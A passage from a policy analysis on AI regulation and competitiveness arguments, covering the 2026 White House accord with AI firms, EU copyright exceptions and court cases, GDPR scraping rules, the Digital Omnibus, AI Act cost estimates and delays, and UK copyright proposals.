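While Congress argued about preemption, the White House negotiated directly with AI companies. In August 2026 it agreed on a voluntary framework for government review of frontier models but kept the rules private, which annoyed smaller developers, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026). On 29 September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments.

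The companies and Trump's AI task force agreed on the accord's first deadlines on 3 December. By 31 December, each company must have both an internal team and an outside auditor monitoring the safety of its models, according to Faisal (2026) in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*. Deadlines for control standards and board reviews follow in January, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. A company that misses a deadline faces no penalty.

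Six of the world's most powerful technology companies have agreed to hire auditors more than a year before Illinois will require them to, and after California's legislators cut audits from SB 53. The companies probably would not all have agreed if they expected audits to make them lose the lead over China. But a voluntary audit may be much lighter than a compulsory one, especially if the company chooses what the auditor sees. The accord also leaves state laws in force, because a voluntary agreement cannot preempt them.

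Trump's own view has changed, though not steadily in one direction. Two weeks before signing the accord, he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", as the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters's *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). In May he had cancelled the signing of a voluntary review scheme because it might get in the way of America's lead. The November position could allow a rule that delayed the country by a few weeks, which the May position would have ruled out.

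He did not say how far behind would be too far. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that the "bad elements" of AI needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

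## EU rules on copyright, personal data and scraping

EU law lets anyone copy works for text and data mining unless the owner has opted out. Legislators adopted that rule in 2019, partly because they feared Europe would fall behind as a place to do research. The EU now tries to make foreign developers follow it too. The main European court cases on AI training have been about the wording of the law rather than foreign competition. The competitiveness argument has had more influence on data protection, where EU governments want to confirm that companies may train AI on personal data without consent.

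### How the copyright directive got two exceptions

When the European Commission proposed a new copyright directive in September 2016, universities often could not tell whether they were allowed to run software over the articles in scientific journals they paid for. American researchers could rely on fair use, and Japan had had an exception for text and data mining since 2009. The Commission warned in its draft that the EU's "competitive position as a research area" would suffer unless the EU removed the uncertainty, and the warning remains in the final directive.

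The Commission proposed an exception for research organizations only. In its impact assessment, it considered covering companies as well but rejected the idea, partly to protect publishers' sales of text and data mining licences to corporate customers such as drug companies. So the Commission used the competitiveness argument for universities but not for start-ups that might have competed with Google.

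Lobbyists wanted a wider copyright exception. Days before the European Parliament voted on 12 September 2018, the European Alliance for Research Excellence (2018) praised Japan in *Japan amends its copyright legislation to meet future demands in AI* for widening its exception that May. The coalition wrote that Japan had acted because of "serious competition from its neighbour, China", which was offering data analytics firms a welcoming legal environment. It urged Parliament not to go "three steps backwards" while other developed countries moved ahead.

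Japan's example supported the lobbyists' case less than they thought. By their own account, Japan had allowed commercial text and data mining since 2009, before any other country changed its law to do so. Nine years later, its government still worried about falling behind China, so a permissive copyright law had evidently not been enough to remove that concern.

Parliament's version let member states add a wider exception, and negotiators then made it compulsory. *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (Kochetkov, 2026) describes the result. Article 3 lets research organizations and cultural heritage institutions, such as libraries and museums, mine works for scientific research if they have lawful access to them. Article 4 lets anyone mine works they can lawfully access, for any purpose, unless the owner has reserved the right. For material online, the owner can do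 this by "machine-readable means".

Research organizations did best, because copyright owners cannot opt their works out of Article 3 or override it by contract. Companies gained an exception that the Commission had not proposed for them, though publishers gained the right to opt their works out of it. Neither exception covers copying from pirate sites.

OpenAI's Chris Lehane complained in 2025 that the opt-outs made access to data less predictable. He is right in the sense that a newspaper can opt out at any time. But a developer in the EU can check for a reservation before copying a page, which gives more certainty than fair use does. The European rule's main drawback for developers is that they lose data, and they lose more as more owners opt out.

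### Recital 106 and models trained abroad

Critics of EU rules can object that the opt-out puts European developers at a disadvantage. A French developer might skip a newspaper that has opted out, while an American competitor copies it in Texas and relies on fair use. The competitor could then sell its model in Paris, trained on articles that the French developer had to leave out.

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, is meant to prevent this. Under Article 53, providers of general-purpose AI models must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including the opt-outs, and must publish a summary of their training data. Recital 106, in the Act's introductory text, adds that the copyright requirement applies to any provider that puts a model on the EU market, wherever the training took place. According to the European Commission's *Recital 106* page, this is so that no provider gains "a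 competitive advantage in the Union market" from lower copyright standards.

This directly counters the premise that foreign rivals escape the burden of a rule. It also weakens the claim that developers will relocate, because the French developer would gain nothing at home by moving its training to Texas.

Lawyers disagree about whether it works. A recital helps judges interpret a law but doesn't bind anyone, and *All AIs on the EU* (2025) points out that Article 53 doesn't mention training abroad. João Pedro Quintais, a copyright scholar at the University of Amsterdam, told MLex, "That's simply not how copyright law works" (*If EU copyright and AI rules conflict over territoriality*, 2025). Training in Texas is subject to American copyright law, even if the model later goes on sale in Europe. The IPKat's *How Anne Frank will (also) have a say on copyright enforcement* argues that Article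 53 sets a condition for selling in the EU rather than applying EU law abroad, so the place of training is irrelevant.

These positions are closer than they sound, since Quintais also told MLex that the Act in practice makes respect for copyright a requirement for entering the EU market. Toys likewise have to meet EU safety standards even if they are made in China. On this reading, an author probably can't sue in Germany over copying in Texas, but the Commission can act against a provider that ignores opt-outs and sells in the EU.

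The Commission would first have to find out about a breach. Kochetkov points out that copyright owners cannot independently inspect a developer's training data and routinely get only the published summary. A newspaper is unlikely to learn from that summary whether a developer respected its opt-out on a particular page. A developer that obeys the rule may therefore still be at a competitive disadvantage to one that breaks it undetected.

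The recital also does not cover models that never reach the EU. Constantin (2026), in *Justice Department sides with OpenAI in publishers' copyright fight*, contrasts it with the department's warning about foreign adversaries that do not have to pay for training data. The contrast is fair for competition inside Europe, but a Chinese developer that sells only in China or builds models for the Chinese army can ignore European opt-outs. Recital 106 therefore does little to answer the race claim. It may even strengthen the access claim, since a foreign company that doesn't want to retrain its model without the opted-out works can keep it out of Europe.

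### The German cases

The photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, a German non-profit that had published a free dataset of nearly six billion links to images with descriptions. Developers used the dataset to train image generators. LAION had downloaded one of his photographs from a stock agency's website to check that the description matched the picture.

The Hamburg regional court ruled for LAION in September 2024 under the research exception. It reasoned that building a free dataset can count as research even if companies later use it commercially. This helps European developers because a non-profit can do some of the copying regardless of opt-outs. A company still needs its own exception to copy the images for training.

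The judges also discussed the agency's terms of use, which banned automated downloading in ordinary English. They were inclined to treat the ban as a machine-readable opt-out because modern AI can read English. The appeal court in Hamburg, which ruled for LAION in December 2025, was not persuaded that software could have done so reliably in 2021, when LAION made the copy. The definition of a machine-readable opt-out affects the European rule's burden on developers more than any speech about China does. If a sentence in a website's terms is enough, developers have to interpret millions of such pages and will probably lose much more data.

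In November 2025 the Munich regional court ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters in Germany. ChatGPT could recite the lyrics of nine well-known German songs in answer to simple requests. The court found that the models had memorized the lyrics and that this was itself copying. The exception for text and data mining (TDM) did not protect OpenAI, because a model that can reproduce a song does more than analyse it.

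The law firm Hannes Snellman took the ruling as a sign that developers in Germany would need licences to train on copyrighted material, and expected OpenAI to appeal. The ruling seems narrower than that. Wyczik's *Lost in (incidental) memorization* criticizes the court for treating accidental memorization as copying, but acknowledges that the court accepted that developers can use the exception to assemble training data. The legal problem arises when the model retains the text. A developer can reduce memorization by removing duplicates from the data, since models mostly memorize text that is repeated many times, but it cannot easily prove that no memorized text remains.

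Even so, song lyrics are a poor example of copyright holding AI back. A developer can license many of them from GEMA alone, and few people need a chatbot to reproduce lyrics.

According to Hannes Snellman, OpenAI argued that users produce the outputs and that training does not store particular works. Neither argument concerns Europe's competitive position. The Hamburg case depended on the purpose of the copying and the form of the opt-out.

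### Like Company v. Google

Like Company, which runs Hungarian news sites, brought the first generative AI case to reach the EU's Court of Justice. It had published an article about a singer who wanted to bring freshwater dolphins to an aquarium at Lake Balaton. When a user asked Google's Gemini chatbot to summarize the article, Gemini described a 25-metre pool that the article did not mention, according to Rijo (2026), in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*. Like Company sued under a separate right that the 2019 directive gives press publishers over online use of their articles.

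A court in Budapest asked the Court of Justice whether training on the articles and answering questions about them infringed that right. In *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling* (Mezei, Kretschmer and colleagues, 2026), the society, a group of scholars, urged the judges to be cautious.

Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the judges, gave his opinion on 3 November 2026. The Court of Justice of the EU's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026) reports that he wanted the Court to reject the questions about training as hypothetical, because there was no evidence that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles. He answered them anyway, writing that the TDM exception generally allows developers to train language models on protected works without a licence.

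*Preserving balance in the EU digital single market* (Bonadio, 2026), a paper that Google funded, gave the company academic support for a stronger argument. It argued that training is not copying, because a model encodes statistical patterns, and that Article 4 would permit training even if it were. The *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) rejected the first argument and accepted the second. It also found that the Article 4 exception does not unreasonably harm copyright owners or conflict with the normal ways they earn money from their works.

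He was less generous about chatbot answers. In his view, Google may infringe the publishers' right if Gemini gets around a paywall or another effective block, or if its answer copies an article's wording so recognizably that the reader no longer needs the original. Anyone may use the facts in the article. Rijo reports that Like Company's dolphin example probably fails this test. Reuters' *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach* (2026) emphasized the risk to Google, but his view on training may matter more to developers in general.

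The judges have yet to rule and don't have to follow Szpunar. If they agree with him about training, European developers will be allowed to train without paying, which is most of what OpenAI asked the White House for. They will still have to leave out works whose owners opted out.

In *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, Schrepel (2026) counted 34 claims about markets in Szpunar's opinion, 18 of them without a source. The claims Schrepel discusses concern licensing, web traffic and the bargaining power of publishers, not foreign rivals. Szpunar also remarked that intellectual property law "can only address a small fraction" of the consequences of AI, which is a good reason for a judge not to decide industrial strategy.

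Schrepel's main criticism also matters for the opt-out. Szpunar thought that publishers had a strong bargaining position because they could block chatbots, which depend on news. But Google uses the same bots for its search engine and Gemini, so a publisher that blocks them may disappear from search results. If that risk keeps publishers from opting out, developers lose less data than the wording of Article 4 suggests. The rule would then be less of a handicap for AI companies and much less useful to the people it was supposed to protect.

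### Scraping personal data

Copyright law may allow a developer to copy a web page that contains someone's name, medical history or opinion of their employer. But the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies to information about identifiable people even when it is public, so a company needs a legal basis to scrape it.

A scraper can't ask millions of strangers for consent, so developers usually rely on "legitimate interest" instead. This requires that the company has a lawful purpose and needs the data for it, and that the interests of the people concerned don't outweigh the company's. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy authorities, accepted that legitimate interest could cover AI training, but it wanted the test applied case by case. Stricter rules protect sensitive data, such as data about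 health or religious belief, which scrapers collect even when developers don't want it.

EU law can delay products. In June 2024 Meta postponed training on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts after the Irish privacy authority asked it to. Meta called the request "a step backwards for European innovation" and said it could not yet launch its Meta AI assistant in Europe, because without local data the product would be second-rate. The delay supports the claim that the rules limit Europeans' access to AI products. But Meta launched the assistant there in March 2025, two months before it started training on their posts, so it evidently needed the posts less than it had said.

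Meta has offices and customers in Europe, which makes it easy to regulate. Clearview AI, an American company that scraped billions of photographs for face recognition, is harder to regulate. Several European authorities have fined it, and it has argued that the GDPR does not apply to it. The complaint that foreign competitors escape a rule is much more convincing when it is about companies like Clearview than when it is about companies that sell to Europeans.

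### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the Commission proposed loosening several of these rules in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The proposal was partly a response to Mario Draghi's 2024 report on Europe's weak competitiveness. The package's AI Act amendments, which delayed some duties, became law in July 2026, but the data protection part is still under negotiation.

The Commission wanted to state in the GDPR that developing and running AI can be a legitimate interest. It also wanted to tolerate some sensitive data remaining in training sets and to narrow the definition of personal data. According to *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026), the package's stated purpose is to cut businesses' compliance costs, saving €5 billion by 2029.

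That figure is weak evidence about AI because it covers the whole package, which also deals with things like cookie banners. It is also an estimate of paperwork savings, and spending less on paperwork does not necessarily make a company competitive with OpenAI.

A bigger problem with the rationale is that the GDPR already applies to foreign companies that serve Europeans, so looser rules would benefit them too. Meta and Google hold far more of Europeans' posts, photographs and searches than any European AI developer does, so the change might help them more than it helps their European competitors. However, a start-up gains more from a clear rule than Meta does, because it can't afford years of argument with regulators.

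In a joint opinion in February 2026, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, supported simpler rules and competitiveness. But they urged legislators not to narrow the definition of personal data, because the GDPR does not protect data outside that definition.

They have had some success. Member states agreed on their position on 21 October, which the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) presents as simplification. According to White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, the member states kept the existing definition. They also kept the Commission's proposal to let companies process personal data to develop or run an AI system on the basis of legitimate interest, without consent. Cornelißen notes in *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) that many providers already do this, though its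 legality is disputed.

Privacy advocates and business both criticized the governments' decision. Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, had already warned of a "land grab" in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence data 'land grab' looms amid proposed digital changes* (2026), saying that everything people had ever entered into digital systems would become "fair game" for AI companies. His organization, noyb, called the decision "digital expropriation" in *AI* (2026). Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) likewise described it as weakening data protection. *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler*, by Sweden's main business confederation, Svenskt Näringsliv, instead accused the governments of retreating from simplification and said that the package had taken a step in entirely the wrong direction.

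Schrems's warning goes too far if companies still have to weigh their interests against those of the people whose data they use, as legitimate interest normally requires. But he has a point that a privacy authority would find it harder to object once the law names AI training as an acceptable purpose. Developers would mostly gain certainty, which has some value, as Meta's delay showed, but they would gain little data that they aren't already using.

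Parliament expects to adopt its own position in February 2027, according to Cornelißen, and must then negotiate with the governments and the Commission. Ströbele Romero (2026) reported in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that Parliament's political groups still disagreed widely in October.

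## The EU AI Act and its postponement

Companies warned from 2021 onwards that the EU's AI Act would drive investment and developers out of Europe. The EU passed it in 2024 anyway, and it included the binding rules for general-purpose models that France, Germany and Italy had resisted. In July 2026, the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems, six days before the first of them were due to apply, so nobody knows what those duties cost in practice. The best-known forecast, €31 billion over five years, is several times too high. When American companies have withheld AI products from Europeans, the obstacle has mostly been data protection or competition law rather than the AI Act.

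### What the Act requires

The Act bans a few uses of AI, such as social scoring, and sets strict rules for uses it classes as high-risk. Some high-risk systems stand alone, like software that screens job applicants or marks exams. Others are safety components in products that EU law already regulates, such as machinery and medical devices. Providers of both kinds of system must check their training data, keep technical records, arrange for human oversight and test for accuracy. General-purpose models have separate rules.

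The Act also covers foreign firms that offer AI to Europeans (Fortune, 2025). A German company can still be worse off than an American one because Europe is usually its first market, while the American company can grow at home and comply later.

### The €31 billion estimate

The European Commission paid for a study of what its 2021 proposal would cost. In *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021) imagined a typical AI system that cost €170,000 to develop. They estimated how long staff would spend on each task and added the price of extra staff, data and security tests. The total came to €29,277 a year for each system, about 17 per cent of its value.

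To scale this up, they estimated the number of AI systems by dividing forecasts of AI investment by €170,000, and assumed that only 10 per cent would be high-risk. They also subtracted the cost of work that companies would do without a law, such as checking that a product works, which they expected to reduce the cost by 36 per cent by 2025. Under their higher investment forecast, companies in the EU would pay €726 million in 2025.

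The Center for Data Innovation, part of the pro-industry American think tank ITIF, published a much larger figure that July. *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, by its analyst Benjamin Mueller, also predicted that AI investment would fall by almost 20 per cent.

Mueller's total is easy to reproduce. In Renda and colleagues' higher forecast, the EU invests about €182 billion in AI from 2021 to 2025, and 17.22 per cent of that is €31.3 billion. His figure for 2025 alone, €10.9 billion, is a little below the study's €11.4 billion, so he may not have used exactly these inputs. The calculation applies the full cost to every AI system in Europe, including spam filters, and assumes that companies would otherwise do none of the work.

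The study's authors objected to both steps in CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act* (2021), published by the Brussels think tank that had led the study. Applying their assumptions one at a time to the same forecast gives these totals:

| Assumptions | Cost in the EU, 2021–2025 |
|---|---|
| Every AI system, no deduction for existing practice | €31.3 billion |
| Every AI system, with the deduction | €24.2 billion |
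| 35 per cent of systems, with the deduction | €8.5 billion |
| 10 per cent of systems, with the deduction | €2.4 billion |

The 35 per cent figure comes from Mueller, who told Tech Monitor that the 10 per cent assumption was arbitrary and that the sectors on the high-risk list made up as much as 35 per cent of the European economy. He was right that nobody knew the true share, as Renda and colleagues acknowledged. But the Act treats only particular uses within a sector as high-risk, such as software that decides who gets into a university, but not software that plans its timetable. Even at 35 per cent, the cost is little more than a quarter of what he announced. In ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Mueller himself said that the debate "rests on what fraction of AI systems will be deemed high risk".

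His sharper answer to the deduction was to ask why Europe needed the law if companies already did the work. A Commission official replied that safety and fundamental rights couldn't depend on companies' goodwill. The deduction is a rough guess because Renda and colleagues estimated each industry's preparedness from how heavily it relies on data.

The predicted fall in investment is less well supported. Tech Monitor puts the lost investment at €10.9 billion, the same as Mueller's figure for compliance costs in 2025. Mueller seems to have counted each euro spent on compliance as a euro not invested, without estimating how investors would react. ITIF (2021) also warned that entrepreneurs would leave but called that cost unquantifiable.

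Mueller's claim about small firms is more serious. He wrote that one high-risk product could cost a business with €10 million in turnover up to €400,000, or about 40 per cent of its profits. That total includes up to roughly €330,000 to set up a quality management system (written procedures for designing and testing products) and have one product assessed, plus €71,400 for annual upkeep. The numbers came from an expert describing a medical device company with 100 employees, and they apply in full only to a firm that has no quality management system. From the second year, upkeep would take about 7 per cent of those profits. Still, Renda and colleagues agreed that the initial cost could keep small companies out of the market.

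The lower estimate of €2.4 billion is also incomplete. It excludes the cost of outside lawyers and consultants, as well as certification, which Renda and colleagues put at €16,800 to €23,000 per system. If every high-risk system needed an independent certificate, the total would roughly double. The final Act lets most providers of stand-alone systems assess themselves, so the true addition should be smaller. *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?*, by Haataja and Bryson, critiques the Commission's analysis and comments on the Center's.

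### The 2023 letter and Mistral

The Commission drafted its proposal before ChatGPT existed. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to add rules that would apply to foundation models whatever their eventual use. Foundation models are large models that other companies adapt to many tasks. More than 150 executives and others replied with an open letter, *Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The signatories included the heads of Siemens and Renault, Meta's chief AI scientist Yann LeCun, all three founders of Mistral, a French start-up then a few months old, and Cédric O, a former French digital minister who was advising Mistral.

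They predicted, without giving numbers or dates, that innovative companies could move abroad and investors could withdraw their capital, leaving a "critical productivity gap" between Europe and America. However, they accepted that the law had to enforce a duty of care, labels on AI-generated content and safety testing before release. They wanted the Act to state broad principles and leave the details to an expert regulator, so they disagreed with Parliament mainly about how detailed the legislation should be.

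A legal scholar interviewed by Fortune (2023) doubted that the letter would change much, because the EU was determined to pass the law. But in November France, Germany and Italy took a similar position to the letter's, circulating a paper that opposed statutory rules for foundation models and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", according to Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023). The codes would initially carry no sanctions, Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023) reported. Mistral and the German developer Aleph Alpha had lobbied for lighter rules.

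According to TechInformed, the governments argued that the dangers come from how people use AI, not from the underlying technology. But a European firm that builds a recruitment tool on another company's model can't see how the developer trained or tested that model. If the developer doesn't have to give the firm any information, the firm has to find the model's faults by itself. This is a problem for Europe, which has far more companies that use foundation models than companies that make them.

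DIGITALEUROPE, which lobbies for the technology industry in Brussels, warned around the same time that regulation could put start-ups out of business. ITPro's *European AI startups risk being "regulated out of existence"* reports that the group cited compliance costs of about €300,000 for a small firm launching a single AI product. That figure was for the high-risk rules, but the dispute by then was about the rules for the underlying models.

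Negotiators reached a compromise in December 2023. Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, though providers of free and open models are exempt from some of this documentation. Providers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations must also evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The compromise includes the code the three governments wanted, but as a voluntary way to show compliance with a binding law that carries fines.

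Mistral did not leave Europe. In February 2024 it announced a partnership with Microsoft, which annoyed members of the European Parliament who had heard it argue for European independence. In September 2025, a month after the Act's new duties began to apply, it raised €1.7 billion in a round led by the Dutch chip equipment maker ASML. Aleph Alpha stopped competing to build the largest models, but its founder said this was because having a European language model was not enough of a business. These two cases don't show whether the Act discouraged others from starting companies, though they involve the two companies the governments most wanted to protect.

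### Draghi's report

Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and former head of the European Central Bank, published his report on European competitiveness in September 2024, a month after the Act entered into force. He criticized the EU for having around 100 technology laws and said that limits on storing and processing data made it harder to assemble training sets. He also reported that close to 30 per cent of the unicorns (start-ups worth over $1 billion) founded in Europe moved their headquarters abroad between 2008 and 2021, mostly to the United States.

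This is better evidence of relocation than a survey of founders' intentions, because the companies actually moved. But they moved before the EU had an AI Act, and Draghi placed much of the blame on a shortage of capital for growing firms. *The Future of European Digital Competitiveness* (Guinea and Sharma, 2025) argues that regulation is holding the digital sector back, and criticizes Draghi because he documented overregulation and weak technology companies but "failed to draw connections" between them.

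Lobbyists have used Draghi's numbers more freely. DIGITALEUROPE (2026) compared the €750–800 billion in extra investment that he said Europe needed each year with regulatory compliance costs of around €500 billion a year. DIGITALEUROPE got the second number by scaling up a 2014 estimate. It covers the whole economy, so it is almost no evidence of what AI rules cost.

The report did not change the Act, but Draghi gave more specific advice in September 2025, when he called for a pause in the high-risk stage until its drawbacks were better understood. A Commission official, Yvo Volman, told members of Parliament the following week that an overall moratorium was "not on the table", according to Newswav's *EU Commission rebuffs calls to press pause on AI Act*.

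### Vance's speech and "stop the clock"

By then the United States had joined in. At the AI summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry" as it was taking off. He criticized the GDPR and the EU's rules for online platforms, and said compliance costs fell hardest on smaller firms. He also said the United States led in AI and intended to stay ahead. Europeans had reason to treat his warning as advice from a competitor, since lighter rules would also help American companies sell in Europe.

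The same week, the Commission announced that it would withdraw a proposed directive that would have made it easier to sue over harm caused by AI. It said it saw no prospect of agreement, and its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, denied giving in to American pressure. The AI Act itself did not change. On the eve of the summit, a week after the Act's first bans took effect, President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of planned AI investment in France. Pledges can fall through, and France's nuclear electricity matters a great deal to investors in data centres, but these investors evidently did not need the Act to be repealed before making their pledges.

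In July 2025 more than 40 European chief executives, including those of Mistral, ASML and Airbus, asked the Commission to "stop the clock" on the Act for two years. They repeated the familiar prediction that Europe would fail to produce AI champions, and complained that the rules were unclear and overlapped. The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, answered, "There is no grace period. There is no pause." Four months later he told Fortune that "a reflection is still ongoing" about delaying parts of the Act.

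The complaint about clarity was much easier to check than the prediction. The Act requires providers to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and technical standards are supposed to explain what that means. A company that follows an official standard is legally presumed to comply. The European standards bodies had missed their 2025 deadlines, so companies were preparing for the rules without the standards that were meant to explain them. EAIF (2025), a federation of AI associations, asked for 12 to 24 more months and for earlier access to near-final drafts.

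Assessors were scarce too. Makers of many medical devices need a certificate from a notified body, an independent organization authorized by a government to inspect products. DIGITALEUROPE (2025) reported that only about 20 of the 44 bodies that certify medical devices planned to apply to assess AI as well. A firm with a compliant product could therefore have had to wait for a certificate before selling it. Renda and colleagues had warned in 2021 that qualified assessors were "in extremely short supply". The shortage was a reason to postpone the rules regardless of competition from other countries.

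### What the Omnibus changed

In its November 2025 Digital Omnibus proposal, the Commission wanted the high-risk duties to start only once standards and other support were ready, subject to final deadlines. KIBV (2026), the German AI association, counted this conditional start among the proposal's "meaningful steps".

Legislators preferred fixed dates, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, delayed the duties for stand-alone systems by 16 months, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products by 12 months, from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Both delays are shorter than the two years the chief executives had wanted. The duties that start in December 2027 will apply even if the standards are still missing.

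The European Union's legislators wrote in the recitals that late standards and slow preparation by national governments had made the burden "heavier than expected". Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* and the law firm CMS give much the same account. Overlap with other laws was also a concern. *Interplay between the AI Act and the EU digital legislative framework* (Graux, Garstka and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Parliament, found that each digital law was well targeted but that together they were very complex.

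Competitiveness clearly helped put the delay on the agenda, but the changes fit the explanation about standards better. Legislators kept most of the high-risk requirements and added bans on apps that create fake nude images or child sexual abuse material. They moved machinery under its own safety law, but the Commission must write equivalent AI requirements into that law. They did not postpone the rules for general-purpose models, which had applied since August 2025. A legislature mainly worried about losing a race with America and China would probably have started with those rules.

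During the negotiations, DIGITALEUROPE's director general, Bonefeld-Dahl (2026), repeated the €31 billion figure in the headline of *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, along with the 20 per cent fall in investment. She also put the cost of complying with the Act at €3.3 billion a year. This matches, perhaps by coincidence, Renda and colleagues' upper estimate for the whole world in 2025, which was more than four times their figure for the EU.

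Her examples are more useful. One manufacturer had a problem with animals setting off safety barriers at night and stopping production, so it developed an AI camera that could tell them from people. It abandoned the project after looking at the Act's requirements and the other checks the camera would need. National cost estimates miss losses like this. But a camera that mistakes a person for an animal could leave a machine running while someone is inside it, so a safety law ought to cover such a product.

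Her example of a car company whose employees create 300 small AI apps a week was less convincing. She said the law could treat each app as a new generative AI model. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original, which is far more than an employee's office tool would use.

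### Products withheld from Europe

Companies have repeatedly launched AI products late in the EU, which supports the access claim in general, but they rarely cited the AI Act as a reason.

| Product | Reason for the delay | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot, 2023 | Data protection questions from the Irish authority | Launched in July 2023, two months after most countries |
| Meta's multimodal Llama models, 2024 | "Unpredictable" regulation, mainly data protection | Licence excluded European companies |
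| Apple Intelligence on iPhones, 2024 | Competition law | Arrived in spring 2025, about five months late |
| OpenAI's Sora video generator, 2024 | No law named | Arrived in February 2025, under three months late |
| Apple's live translation for AirPods, 2025 | Competition law | Arrived in December 2025, three months late |

Apple blamed the delay of Apple Intelligence in Europe on the Digital Markets Act, which makes the largest platforms open parts of their systems to competitors. Its account is plausible because Europeans could use the features earlier on Macs, which that law did not cover, whereas the AI Act does not distinguish between phones and laptops. Still, Apple chose to withhold the features rather than give rivals the access it thought the law required, so the delay was partly a tactic in its dispute with the Commission.

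OpenAI also kept Sora out of the United Kingdom and Switzerland, neither of which has an AI Act. Meta's refusal to release its new Llama models in Europe is the strongest case for the access claim, because it affected developers who wanted to build on the models, not only consumers waiting for a feature. But Meta's main concern was whether the GDPR, which is years older than the AI Act, let it train on Europeans' data. A rule that predated the Act by years also delayed Meta's chatbot.

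The British government's 2026 impact assessment on copyright and AI cites a trade group's survey, which found that nearly 60 per cent of developers in the EU and the UK had delayed launches and that more than a third had removed or downgraded features to comply with regulation. Because the respondents included British firms and the question covered regulation in general, the survey can't show how much of the delay was due to the AI Act.

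### Who signed the code of practice

The general-purpose rules offer a more direct test, because they took effect on schedule. The Commission published the code of practice in July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. About two dozen companies signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Mistral accepted it in the same month that it asked for the Act to be postponed. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and the first list of signatories included no Chinese developer.

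Meta refused to sign the code. Its policy chief, Joel Kaplan, said that it went beyond the Act and would "throttle" the development and deployment of frontier models in Europe. Google signed but warned that the Act and the code risked slowing Europe down. A company may sign a code it considers harmful to avoid closer scrutiny, so the signatures show only that most large developers preferred complying to leaving Europe.

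None of these companies had left the EU by March 2026. In its impact assessment, the British government considered whether strict transparency duties might lead frontier developers to withdraw their models from the UK. It wrote that this "has not been seen in the EU", but cautioned that the outcome would depend on how demanding the duties were. The EU's duties were then only seven months old, and the Commission could not fine providers for breaking them until August 2026. Meta kept its AI assistant available in Europe, and it remains bound by the Act whether or not it signs the code.

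## The UK copyright exception and the delayed AI bill

The British government has twice proposed a copyright exception to attract AI developers and backed away both times. It withdrew the first proposal in February 2023, after publishers, musicians and a House of Lords committee objected. It stopped backing the second in March 2026, because the evidence was limited and the AI and creative industries could not agree. It has also not introduced a promised law on frontier models. In December 2026 a senior minister rejected the idea of such a law because it could leave Britain without access to the best models.

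### The 2022 proposal

Since 2014, British law has let people with lawful access to a work copy it for text and data mining (TDM), but only for non-commercial research. In June 2022, the Intellectual Property Office announced that it would extend the exception to any purpose. Copyright owners could still have charged for access to their works, but could not have opted out of mining. The change would have made British law looser than the EU's, and the government said it would make the country more competitive as a place for data mining companies.

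In January 2023 a House of Lords committee called the planned copyright exception misguided and told the Intellectual Property Office to pause it and publish an assessment of its effect on the creative industries. George Freeman, the science minister, told MPs on 1 February that the government would not go ahead with it. Officials then tried to get AI companies and copyright owners to agree on a voluntary code, but gave up a year later.

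### An exception with an opt-out

Labour won the 2024 election and reopened the question that December with a consultation. The government preferred a commercial exception with an opt-out, much like the EU's. The next month Matt Clifford, an investor advising the prime minister, recommended in his AI Opportunities Action Plan that Britain make its text and data mining rules "at least as competitive as the EU".

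Matching the EU was a modest goal. It might have stopped a start-up from choosing Paris over London, but it would have given a developer in California little reason to move its training to Britain. Most frontier training takes place in the United States, where developers rely on fair use and don't have to check for opt-outs.

More than 11,500 people and organizations responded to the consultation. Of those who used the online form, 88 per cent wanted developers to need a licence in every case, and 3 per cent chose the government's preferred option, the opt-out. Campaigns by artists had encouraged people to respond, so these figures don't measure public opinion. But they do show that the opt-out, which the government had offered as a compromise, had little support among these respondents.

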